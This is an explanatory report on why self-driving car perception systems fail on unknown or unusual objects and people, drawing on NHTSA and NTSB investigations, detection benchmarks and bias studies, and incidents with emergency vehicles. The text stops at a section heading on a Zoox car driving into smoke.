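NHTSA eventually concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. Its report *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024, covers 956 reported crashes of all kinds. NHTSA set aside 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. Of the other 467, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver had time to avoid or lessen. In the rest, the car left the road, 145 times on a slippery surface and 111 times after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes.

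Tesla had already filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles, 23V838, on 12 December 2023. The remedy was a software update with more effective driver warnings. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could also lose access to the steering feature, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*. As NHTSA describes it, the recall did not require changes to how the cars detect emergency vehicles.

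NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, on the day it closed the investigation, to check whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also asks why Tesla left other, apparently related updates out of the recall.

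By 28 January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether the update prevents crashes. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on the recall query as of early October 2026.

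## Objects that fit none of the trained classes

Most detectors' class lists have no entry for an armchair lying in the road. According to *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), most deployed detectors also have no explicit mechanism for handling objects outside their list.

When a detector encounters an object outside its trained classes, such as an armchair, it can output the closest trained class, treat the object as background, or output a generic label such as "other" if engineers included one. Training often encourages detectors to treat such objects as background, because it penalises a box drawn around an unlabelled armchair in a training image as a false detection.

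A segmentation model assigns a class to every lidar point instead of drawing boxes, so it must label even objects that fit none of its classes. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that classified an armchair on the road as "road". *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a similar model classified a chair as "other vehicle" with high certainty. The second error is much safer, because a planner would steer around a vehicle but would treat "road" as free space.

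### Why a high score can be misleading

Many models calculate their class scores with a function called softmax. The network first produces a raw number for each class, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits $z$ into scores that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the list is "car", "truck" and "pedestrian", and an invented network outputs the logits 2, 8 and 0 for an ordinary truck. The score for "truck" is $e^8/(e^2+e^8+e^0)$, or 0.997. For a garden shed that has fallen off a trailer, the network outputs −4, 2 and −6. Each logit is six lower than for the truck, so the evidence for every class is far weaker, but the score for "truck" is still 0.997.

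Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. A truck score of 0.997 therefore means that the shed's truck logit is much higher than its car and pedestrian logits, but it is not evidence that the training data contained anything like the shed.

Other detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once. These detectors don't have to choose a class, but if every score is below the threshold, the software drops the shed and the planner receives no information about it.

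### The Tempe crash

A generic label does not solve the problem if the rest of the software handles it badly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Uber's list had "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicyclist" and "other", so she was not an unknown object in the strict sense, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what it did instead:

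| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
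| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, which for a vehicle was usually to follow its lane. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second would have moved 1.4 metres sideways between the second and third rows of the table, enough to estimate a direction whatever the object is. But the class changed from "other" to "vehicle", so the system started again from a single position, which gives no direction.

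The goals the system assigned to objects made this worse. "Other" objects had none, so the system treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, and the NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could predict that they would cross, but only from their measured velocity and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, so a correct label in one or two frames would not have been enough.

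The car was travelling at about 71 km/h. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, so it could still have stopped if the system had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly then.

The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only about 22 metres away. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second for fear of false alarms. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the severity of an impact. Braking at 7 m/s² for the full 22 metres would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 28 km/h, ignoring the time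 the brakes need to respond.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the distraction of the operator supervising the car. She had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor management of safety risks, including its weak oversight of operators. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each car to one.

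After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and brakes as hard as it is allowed to even if braking can only soften the impact. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own claim about a crash it had already studied, and it does not separate the effects of the changes.

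### Obstacles outside the braking specification

The car also had City Safety, Volvo's automatic braking system, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with City Safety active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

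The NTSB lists City Safety's targets as vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, with a maximum speed of 69 km/h for the pedestrian and cyclist functions. Armchairs, ladders and fallen cargo are not on the list. If City Safety fails to brake for a ladder, this may be because Volvo never specified ladders as a target. In that case, more pictures of ladders in the training data would not help unless Volvo also added ladders to the list. An investigator should therefore read the specification before blaming the training data. A short list can be reasonable, because a system that brakes for every unidentified object will sometimes brake for a plastic bag.

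### A class for everything else

The simplest way to catch unknown objects is to train the model on a generic class. Developers supply examples of miscellaneous objects, and the model labels anything similar "other" or "object". A variant trains detectors to separate objects from background without using class names.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested object detectors on *CODA*, their collection of 5,937 unusual road objects in 1,500 scenes. They ignored class names in scoring and measured average recall, the share of objects found, averaged over several requirements for how closely a box must fit. The best detector, RetinaNet, scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on ordinary driving images. RetinaNet's recall on CODA was 23.2% when a box only had to overlap the object by half. The variants without class names scored between 7.4% and 10.6%, so dropping the names didn't solve the problem.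 ORE, a detector designed to mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown", scored 8.3% overall and 3.4% on the new classes alone.

These results are now old, and they may not measure only how detectors handle new objects. Most of CODA's objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar items. Nekrasov and colleagues object that such items may also appear in the training images. If they appear there without labels, the detector has learned to treat them as background, which is a different failure from missing an object that was absent from the training images. Li, Chen and colleagues labelled only the difficult objects in each scene, so they report recall without precision, and their scores don't measure false alarms.

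To build their STU benchmark, Nekrasov and colleagues put objects that did not occur in the training data, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, on quiet roads and recorded them with lidar. One of their models used a generic class learned from benches, bins, advertising posts and other miscellaneous objects. Its average precision for finding the points on unknown objects was only 3.9. With the threshold set low enough to catch 95% of those points, it also flagged 79% of the points on ordinary things.

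The generic class probably failed because its examples were too alike. Li, Xiang and colleagues note that these leftover points come mostly from a few repeated objects, such as bins, parking meters and lamps, so a model learns to recognize those objects rather than unfamiliar objects in general.

Li, Xiang and colleagues train their model on artificial obstacles made from the road itself. A program picks a random patch of road in a lidar scan and generates a smooth random pattern over it. It raises the points where the pattern is highest, keeps the largest connected lump and labels it unknown. The lumps have no consistent shape, so the model can't do the training task by memorising one kind of object. The method also adjusts its scores for the large differences in how often classes appear. They report an AP of 61.3 on STU, more than ten times the previous best.

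That is a large improvement, but STU is a favourable test for detecting objects on a road. It covers only clear daytime conditions, and most of its objects stand on the road surface. It also scores only objects that are within 50 metres and return at least five lidar points, but a car braking at 7 m/s² from 108 km/h needs 64 metres to stop.

### Obstacles without names

A car can avoid an armchair without classifying it. Software can remove the lidar points on the ground and group the rest into clusters, each marking a place occupied by something solid. These clusters have no class attached.

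To find candidates for CODA, Li, Chen and colleagues used a rule that compares neighbouring laser beams. Suppose two beams are separated by an angle $\alpha$ and return distances $d_1$ and $d_2$, with $d_1$ the longer. The angle between the longer beam and the line that joins the two points satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{d_2\sin\alpha}{d_1 - d_2\cos\alpha}.$$

If $\theta$ is above a fixed threshold, the points belong to the same cluster. With beams 0.2 degrees apart and distances of 20 and 19.9 metres, $\theta$ is about 35 degrees, so the points probably lie on one surface. With distances of 20 and 15 metres, $\theta$ is 0.6 degrees, so the nearer point probably belongs to a separate object.

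The program then drew a box around each cluster in the camera image. It removed boxes that lay mostly on background, such as buildings and vegetation, or that an ordinary detector had already identified. On the part of CODA from the KITTI dataset, the program found 45% of large unusual objects and 24% of medium-sized ones, compared with 8% and 7% for Faster R-CNN. Li, Chen and colleagues had not used the program to select the objects in that part, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

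The method still missed more than half of the large objects. It deliberately discards clusters that are small or far away, and removing the ground also removes low objects such as tin cans and small branches. Nekrasov and colleagues note that ground removal is sensitive to its settings and loses many smaller objects. The background filter relies on a segmentation model with a fixed list of classes. If that model labels an armchair as "road", the filter could delete a cluster that lidar had found correctly.

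Clusters also don't show whether an object is moving. In *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception*, Peri (2026) argues that accurate motion estimates matter more for evasive manoeuvres than class names do. He trained a model to estimate how each point moved between two lidar scans. Using data from several kinds of lidar, the model improved on earlier methods by 5.1% on Waymo's data and 35.2% on nuScenes. Such estimates would have been useful in Tempe because they don't depend on a stable class. But they can't reveal a stationary armchair by themselves, so a car would need estimates of both motion and occupancy.

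### Scores for unfamiliarity

Engineers can also keep an existing model and calculate from its outputs how unfamiliar each object is. The simplest method treats a low softmax score as a warning. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, is high when the model spreads its scores over several classes. Both measures give the same result for the truck and the shed in the earlier example, because the two objects have identical softmax scores. Two other measures use the logits directly. The highest logit is 8 for the truck and 2 for the shed, and the energy score, $-\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, is about −8 for the truck and −2 for the shed. These two measures should therefore work better in theory.

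*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tested all four on real lidar recordings of objects such as boxes, chairs, ladders and shopping trolleys, in clear weather, snow, rain and darkness. The table gives the percentage chance that a random point on an unknown object is scored as more suspicious than a random point on a known one; guessing would give 50.

| Segmentation model | Softmax score | Entropy | Highest logit | Energy |
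|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former | 26 | 27 | 35 | 38 |
| LCPS-lidar | 79 | 80 | 46 | 47 |
| Mask4Former-3D | 79 | 78 | 76 | 71 |

The advantage of logits over softmax scores did not hold up across networks. Logits did better with P3Former but much worse with LCPS-lidar. P3Former's results are all below 50, which means its scores ranked unknown objects as more familiar than known ones. An engineer can't choose a score from theory alone, because a score that works with one network may be useless with another.

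LIDO, the most balanced method in the test, uses the network's internal features as well as its class predictions. It reached 92 on the same measure, but with the threshold set to catch 95% of unknown points, it also flagged 32.7% of the known ones.

This rate is unusable because unknown points are so rare. The test set averages about 308 per scan. If a scan also contains 100,000 known points, which is typical of STU's similar lidar, LIDO would flag about 293 unknown points correctly and 32,700 known points wrongly, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged points would belong to an unknown object. Using a threshold set on separate recordings, Yan and colleagues report a similar figure, a 1.07% overlap between the points flagged as unknown and the points that really were unknown. The threshold also lowered the average score for recognising the known classes from 41.0% to 23.0%, because many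 correctly labelled points became "unknown".

The method with artificial lumps was not tested on DriveOSS, so the poor results on that dataset don't contradict the method's AP of 61.3 on STU. A fair comparison would require running it on DriveOSS, particularly on the recordings in rain and snow.

Disagreement between models can also indicate an unknown object. Nekrasov and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a segmentation model, which gave an AP of 5.2 on STU. They also ran part of a single model 50 times while switching off random connections, which gave an AP of 0.1. Disagreement helps little when all the copies make the same confident mistake. The results also depend heavily on the recordings. At 95% recall, the three copies wrongly flagged 58% of known points in the test recordings, but 37% in the smaller validation set, according to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR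 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

### Matching objects to text

Open-vocabulary detectors take an image and a set of phrases, such as "armchair" and "ladder", instead of relying on a fixed list of classes. The detector converts each phrase and each image region into a list of numbers, compares the phrases with the regions, and outputs boxes labeled with the best-matching phrases. OWLv2, which improved results for known rare classes in *FOMO-3D*, is an open-vocabulary detector.

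The list of classes can now be changed without retraining, but someone still has to write it. Adding a general term such as "obstacle" may not cover the objects the writer leaves out. Whether a chair is an obstacle, for example, depends on where it stands, and captions on the web seldom describe chairs as obstacles.

Words can also mean different things on the web and in driving data. In Peri's example, "truck" often means a pickup on the web but may mean a heavy goods vehicle in a driving dataset. He reports that GroundingDINO, an open-vocabulary detector, had an AP of 48 on the COCO photographs without training on any of them, compared with 33 for the best detectors that learn from a few examples. COCO contains mostly everyday objects common on the web, so the result does not show how well the detector would find debris on a road. To correct mismatched meanings, Peri proposes giving the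 detector a few pictures and a written description of each class, so developers must know in advance which objects they want it to find.

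## Familiar classes in unfamiliar forms

Detectors also fail on objects that belong to a trained class. A person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian, and a flatbed trailer is a vehicle. Driving datasets contain thousands of examples of both classes, but most examples within each class look alike. The imbalance factor doesn't reveal this because it only counts labels. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper about sharing driving data with the public, mentions an extreme case in which one of Google's self-driving cars encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. Detectors also have trouble with children, people in reflective clothing and foreign cars, which are much more ordinary.

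### Age, sex and skin tone

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors trained by other researchers, four general and four specialised in pedestrians. The test used street pictures from CityPersons, BDD100K, and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two people labelled the age and sex of every pedestrian who was at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. Of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label, 591 (2.9%) were children. A pedestrian counted as missed if no "person" box overlapped the labelled box by more than half.

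| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX (general) | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| CSP (pedestrians only) | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| PRNet (pedestrians only) | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Mean of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults, with an average gap of 20 percentage points. The ratio varied widely between detectors. Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, while PRNet missed them only 1.4 times as often.

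This failure differs from the one in nuScenes, where CenterPoint found nearly all pedestrians but usually labelled the children as adults. Here, detecting a child as a "person" counted as correct, so confusion with adults can't explain the misses.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they are small in the image. The boxes around children and the boxes around missed pedestrians are both mostly small, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. A better test would compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. If detectors missed both equally often, a sharper camera might help more than new training data. If they still missed children more often, body shape or a shortage of training examples would be the more likely cause. Li and colleagues labelled only the test pictures, so their results can't show how many children the detectors had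 trained on.

The average miss rate for children rose from 41% by day to 63% at night, and for adults from 19% to 38%. The gap between children and adults grew by about three points, but the night pictures contained only about 70 children, so that growth could easily be due to chance. The miss rate by day was about 17% for both men and women. At night it was 33% for men and 37% for women, and this nighttime difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

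Only BDD100K had enough variety in skin tone, with 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of the light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% of the dark-skinned ones. Three of the general detectors showed a significant difference, missing light-skinned people more often by 2.2 to 3.9 points. The first version of the study, from August 2023, reported that dark-skinned people were missed more often, by about 7.5 points. News reports from that time give this figure, which the revised study doesn't support. The specialised detectors missed between 43% and 65% of both groups in these pictures, so their results are weak evidence either way.

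### Reflective clothing

Automatic emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In a study published in January 2025, the IIHS, an American research body funded by insurers, tested whether conspicuous clothing and street lighting help these systems at night.

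The institute used three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that each car approached an adult-sized dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h) while the dummy crossed its path. The crossing was unlit, lit at 10 lux, or lit at the federally recommended 20 lux. Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* lists the dummy's four outfits as black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with reflective strips, and black trousers with a highly reflective jacket.

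The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester hit it once. The CR-V and CX-5 never slowed down when the dummy wore reflective strips. A human driver would probably notice the strips first, which is why road workers wear them. AAA, the American motoring association, notes that first responders commonly wear such clothing too, so some cars may have more trouble detecting the ambulance crew at a crash scene than the bystanders.

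Reflective material can't explain all of the CR-V's collisions, however. If each outfit had an equal share of the runs, half of the runs involved a reflective outfit. Even if the CR-V hit the dummy in all of those, it must also have hit it in about two thirds of the runs with plain black or white clothing to reach 84% overall.

The IIHS did not examine the cars' training data, so its test doesn't show why the strips caused trouble. The training images may include few people wearing reflective strips on dark clothes at night. Or the strips may reflect so much of the headlights' light that the camera can't pick out the body's outline, much as flare from flashing lights can hide a vehicle. The Forester's result shows that a car on sale in 2023 could cope with these outfits, but the three cars differ in sensors and software as well as training.

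The institute's standard test may also be too narrow. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the child and adult dummies in that test both wear black shirts and blue trousers, and that the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version. If manufacturers tune their systems to do well in the rating, they have little reason to test them with other clothes.

### The wheelchair user who moves backwards

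Discussions of self-driving cars and disability often include a story from Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. In *We Count*, a talk from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, Treviranus says that in 2015 she tested several machine-learning models for guiding vehicles through intersections. She gave them the case of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, and every model would have driven on and hit the friend. The developers asked Treviranus to come back once the models had been exposed to more data about wheelchair users at intersections. When she did, the models produced the same result "with greater confidence".

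Her explanation is that the added data taught the models that people in wheelchairs move forwards. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If all of the $n$ wheelchair users in a dataset move forwards, a standard cautious estimate of the chance that the next one moves backwards is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

With ten examples the estimate is 8%, and with a thousand it is 0.1%. The extra data improves the model's predictions for most wheelchair users but makes it more likely to be wrong about this one. A few examples of people moving backwards would correct the estimate, and so would relying more on measured movement than on what is typical for the class.

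The story is a first-hand recollection of an unpublished test, though. Nobody else can repeat the experiment, because Treviranus does not name the models or their developers in the talk, or give the number of trials or the data added between the two tests. An earlier article, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), describes a friend called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backwards with his feet, faster than most pedestrians walk. Treviranus predicts there that machines will misunderstand him but doesn't mention testing any, although according to the talk the first test took place two years before the article. The friend in the talk is a woman, so she may be someone else, or Treviranus may have changed the details for privacy.

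Later versions of the story differ. Frazee (2020), in *Medical assistance in dying, public confidence*, retells an interview with Treviranus and mentions six driverless car prototypes and a simulation based on video footage. In DREDF (2022), a brief from an American disability-rights organisation, a researcher tests "a model" that fails to recognise the woman as a person. That is a recognition error, whereas Treviranus describes a wrong prediction about someone the model may well have recognised. The brief calls the evidence anecdotal, and it is best to treat it that way. No real car hit anyone, and the story can't show how often such errors happen or whether current systems make them.

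Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, gives better-documented reasons to expect the problem: developers often discard unusual data as noise, and disabilities take so many forms that even a large dataset may contain too few examples of any one of them. Balancing data by gender is fairly easy by comparison. Adding a thousand ordinary wheelchair users to a dataset would give it enough examples of wheelchairs, but it wouldn't help a system handle a wheelchair user who travels backwards or one who is chasing a duck.

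### Cars from another country

Even cars, the most common class, differ between places. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a lidar detector, PointRCNN, separately on five driving datasets and tested each version on all five. One dataset, KITTI, was recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather. Three came from the United States, and the fifth, nuScenes, came from Boston and Singapore.

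On nearby, unobstructed cars in Waymo's American data, the detector trained on that data had an average precision (AP) of 85.3, while the one trained on KITTI's German data had an AP of 11.9. The KITTI-trained detector found most of the cars but drew the boxes too small. The test accepted a box only if it overlapped the labelled box by at least 70%, measured as the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. If a predicted box lies inside the true one but is 20% smaller in length and 10% smaller in both width and height, the overlap is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65%, and the car counts as missed.

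Wang and colleagues checked this in the other direction by testing all five versions on KITTI with a looser requirement of about 40% overlap. The detectors trained on other datasets then did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

The error arises because lidar hits only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars it was trained on. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about five metres long, while in Germany it was a Volkswagen Golf about four metres long.

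To correct for this, the researchers calculated the difference in average height, width and length between the two countries' cars. They then resized every car in the original training set by that difference, along with the lidar points on it, and briefly trained the detector further. Separately, they tried adding the average difference to the size of each predicted box, and training the detector further on ten labelled lidar scans from the new place.

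| Trained on → tested on | No correction | Output boxes resized | Training cars resized | Ten local scans | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 16.2 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| KITTI → Argoverse | 27.7 | 9.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 3.9 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 |

Resizing the cars in the training data recovered between 43% and 68% of the loss. This required no labels from the new place except average car sizes, which the researchers took from the target datasets but could also have taken from sales records. Adding the average size difference to the detector's output usually made the results worse. The detector had already adjusted the size of its boxes somewhat in response to the lidar points, so the full correction went too far.

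Some of the remaining loss may come from differences between the lidars rather than geography. A car in Waymo's data has about ten times as many points on it as one in nuScenes. When scored on position and outline from above, the detector trained on nuScenes did better on Waymo's data (78.8) than on its own (73.4), presumably because Waymo's better sensors made the test easier. The experiments also cover only cars, and average sizes would not help a detector with the unfamiliar paint of a foreign ambulance.

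They also wouldn't help with a kind of vehicle that the original dataset lacks. The autorickshaw, a three-wheeled taxi, is common in Indian cities and has its own class in the Indian Driving Dataset, but neither KITTI nor nuScenes has a class for it. A typical one is about 2.6 metres long and 1.3 metres wide. If a detector labelled it a car and drew a box of 4 by 1.7 metres around it, the overlap seen from above would be only 50%. The planner would then treat some free road as blocked, which is a fairly safe mistake. Missing the autorickshaw, or labelling it a motorcycle and drawing the box too small, would be more dangerous.

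### Vehicles at unusual angles

A local vehicle can also look unfamiliar, for example when it is lying on its side. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) rendered 3D models of familiar objects, including fire engines and school buses, in random positions and orientations. Inception-v3, a network that assigns a class to a whole image, recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified about 97% of the poses tested. It classified one school bus as a punching bag with near certainty. YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, also failed on about three quarters of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified.

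Most of the random orientations behind the 97% figure put a bus at an angle it would never have on a road, so the figure is not an error rate for traffic. The networks are also old, and the billions of web images used to train some newer models probably include many more overturned vehicles. But the result shows that a network can learn a class from many pictures without learning what the object looks like from all sides, since nearly all the pictures show it the usual way up. This matters for driving when, for example, a lorry has overturned. A fair test would compare a detector's recall on upright and overturned vehicles at the same distance.

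### Rare or merely hard

Children, wheelchairs and foreign cars are known variations that can be tested directly, but developers also need a way to find rare forms that nobody has listed. In the Waymo study *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues propose measuring how unusual each object is for the detector.

The method starts with a detector trained on a small, fully labelled set. Inside the network, each detected object corresponds to a list of numbers, its features, and similar objects usually have similar features. Ordinary saloon cars therefore form a dense crowd, while an oversized lorry lies in a nearly empty region. The researchers shorten the lists and train a second model, a normalising flow, to estimate the density around each object. The flow is a reversible function that turns the features $x$ into new numbers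 $z$ that follow a bell curve, for which the density is easy to calculate. The density of the original features is then

$$\ln p(x) = \ln p(z) + \ln\left|\det\frac{dz}{dx}\right|,$$

where the last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. The rarity score is $-\ln p(x)$. An object that scores ten points higher than another lies in a region about 22,000 times less dense.

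The objects with the highest scores in Waymo's public dataset included flatbed trailers, a motorcycle under a trailer, and a truck's loading ramp. Some were mislabeled ordinary objects, so a person still has to check what the method finds.

Jiang and colleagues argue that searching instead for objects on which the detector does badly mixes two problems. The detector may be unsure about an object because the training data contains few like it, which more examples can fix. But it may also be unsure because the object is hard to detect however many examples the training data contains, such as a car behind a hedge with three lidar points on it.

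Researchers tested the distinction between rare and hard objects by training five copies of a detector from different random starting weights and measuring how much the copies' scores for each object varied. They used large vehicles, those over seven metres long, as the known example of a rare form. Because scores vary for both rare and hard objects, they tried to remove the hard ones by keeping only objects within 50 metres that had more than 200 lidar points. This crude filter raised the share of large vehicles among the selected objects from 13.7% to 24.6%, compared with 30.6% for a density-based method and 2.6% for random selection.

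Next they trained on a tenth of the recordings with full labels, plus human labels for 1,268 selected vehicles, about 3% of those in the remaining recordings:

| Vehicles selected for labelling | AP, all vehicles | AP, large vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 37.8 |
| Random | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Those the detector got most wrong | 86.5 | 34.1 |
| Those on which five detectors disagreed | 86.9 | 35.3 |
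| The same, without the hard ones | 88.6 | 47.8 |
| Those with the lowest density | 88.2 | 48.3 |
| Those with the largest predicted boxes | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Labelling the detector's worst errors did not improve its detection of large vehicles, even though the researchers used the true labels to find those errors. Detection improved when they removed the hard objects. This supports the distinction between rare and hard objects, though only for one class and one dataset.

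Simply choosing the largest boxes worked slightly better for large vehicles than the density method did. This is to be expected, because the test defined rarity by size, which favors a method that selects for size. The density method did better over all vehicles, which suggests that it also found other rare forms, but the study did not test those separately.

The best version combined density with the filter and used a more powerful program to label the remaining vehicles. The AP for large vehicles was 41.9 with the program's labels alone and 57.1 when people also labelled the selected 3%. Doubling the number of selected vehicles raised it to 61.2, slightly above the 60.2 that the detector reached with every vehicle labelled by hand. This was still far below the 90 for ordinary vehicles, so part of the problem is that the recordings contain too few large vehicles, unless long vehicles are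 also harder to box accurately.

The density method calculates features only for objects that the detector has found, so it can't select missed objects for labelling. The detector usually draws some kind of box around a lorry with an odd shape, and the lorry can then receive a high rarity score. A child whom the detector misses altogether gets no score.

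## How recognition errors become dangerous driving

Missing a child in a test picture only lowers a detector's score, but on the road it leads to a collision if the child is in the car's path and no other sensor, rule or person makes up for the error. A car can also recognise everything around it and still block an ambulance. So when a driverless taxi does something dangerous near a fire engine or a school bus, it takes some work to find out whether its training data were at fault.

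### When training data deserve the blame

An incident can be blamed on training data if four things are true: the car met a condition that was rare in the data, such as thick smoke across a lane; the perception system failed on it; retraining with suitable examples fixes the failure; and nothing else, such as a blocked sensor, a planning rule or a mistake by remote staff, explains the incident.

When a perception system fails to recognise an object that is scarce in its training data, the scarcity may have caused the failure, but the combination doesn't prove it. Ma and colleagues found that a detector's design can also cause it to miss rare objects.

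A developer could test whether more training data fixes the failure by replaying the car's sensor recordings in simulation. Suppose the original software drives into the smoke in 90 of 100 slightly varied replays, and a copy retrained with 5,000 images of smoke does so in 10. The developer would still need to compare this with a copy retrained with 5,000 ordinary images. If that copy drives into the smoke in 85 replays, the smoke images made the difference, but if it does so in only 15, almost any further training would have helped.

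Looking for causes other than training data matters because software that runs after the detector can misuse a good detection or cause errors itself. In Tempe, for example, Uber's system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. But training data can still be one of several causes of a failure. If a car is unsure whether a bus's lights are flashing and a remote worker gives it the wrong answer, either a better-trained model or a correct answer from the worker would have prevented the mistake.

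Outsiders can seldom complete the test because the companies hold both the training data and the recordings of the event. For the incidents below, the public record doesn't show how many relevant examples any company had.

### A fire engine in San Francisco, an ambulance in Austin

On the night of 17 August 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, entered a San Francisco junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. Cruise said the car had distinguished the siren from the background noise and identified the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view. But buildings hid the fire engine until it was close, its path was hard to predict because it was using the oncoming lane to get past a red light, and the taxi braked too late.

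If that account is right, perception worked, and more pictures of fire engines would not have helped. Prediction models also learn from data, so recordings of emergency vehicles on the wrong side of the road might have helped. In the simulated tests by Zhu and colleagues, such models did worst when the emergency vehicle drove through a red light or a stop sign. A planning rule could also have helped, such as one that slows the car at a blind junction when it detects a siren. But the account comes from the company whose car crashed, and outsiders can't check it against the recordings.

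Much less is public about the Waymo taxi that blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026. According to HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, the ambulance was responding to a fatal shooting at a bar when the taxi froze in its way, and a police officer had to drive the taxi aside. The article gives no technical cause, and a bystander's video would not distinguish between three possible explanations. The taxi may have failed to recognise the ambulance, it may have recognised the ambulance and stopped to yield, which is the wrong response for a car in the only free lane, or it may have been waiting for remote advice.

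HotHardware also reports that first responders told regulators the driverless fleets, Waymo's in particular, were "backsliding". A company normally collects more recordings over time, so a shortage of data would not by itself make a fleet worse. A software change or a move to busier areas could make it worse. There may also be more taxis on the road to get in the way.

### The Zoox car that drove into smoke

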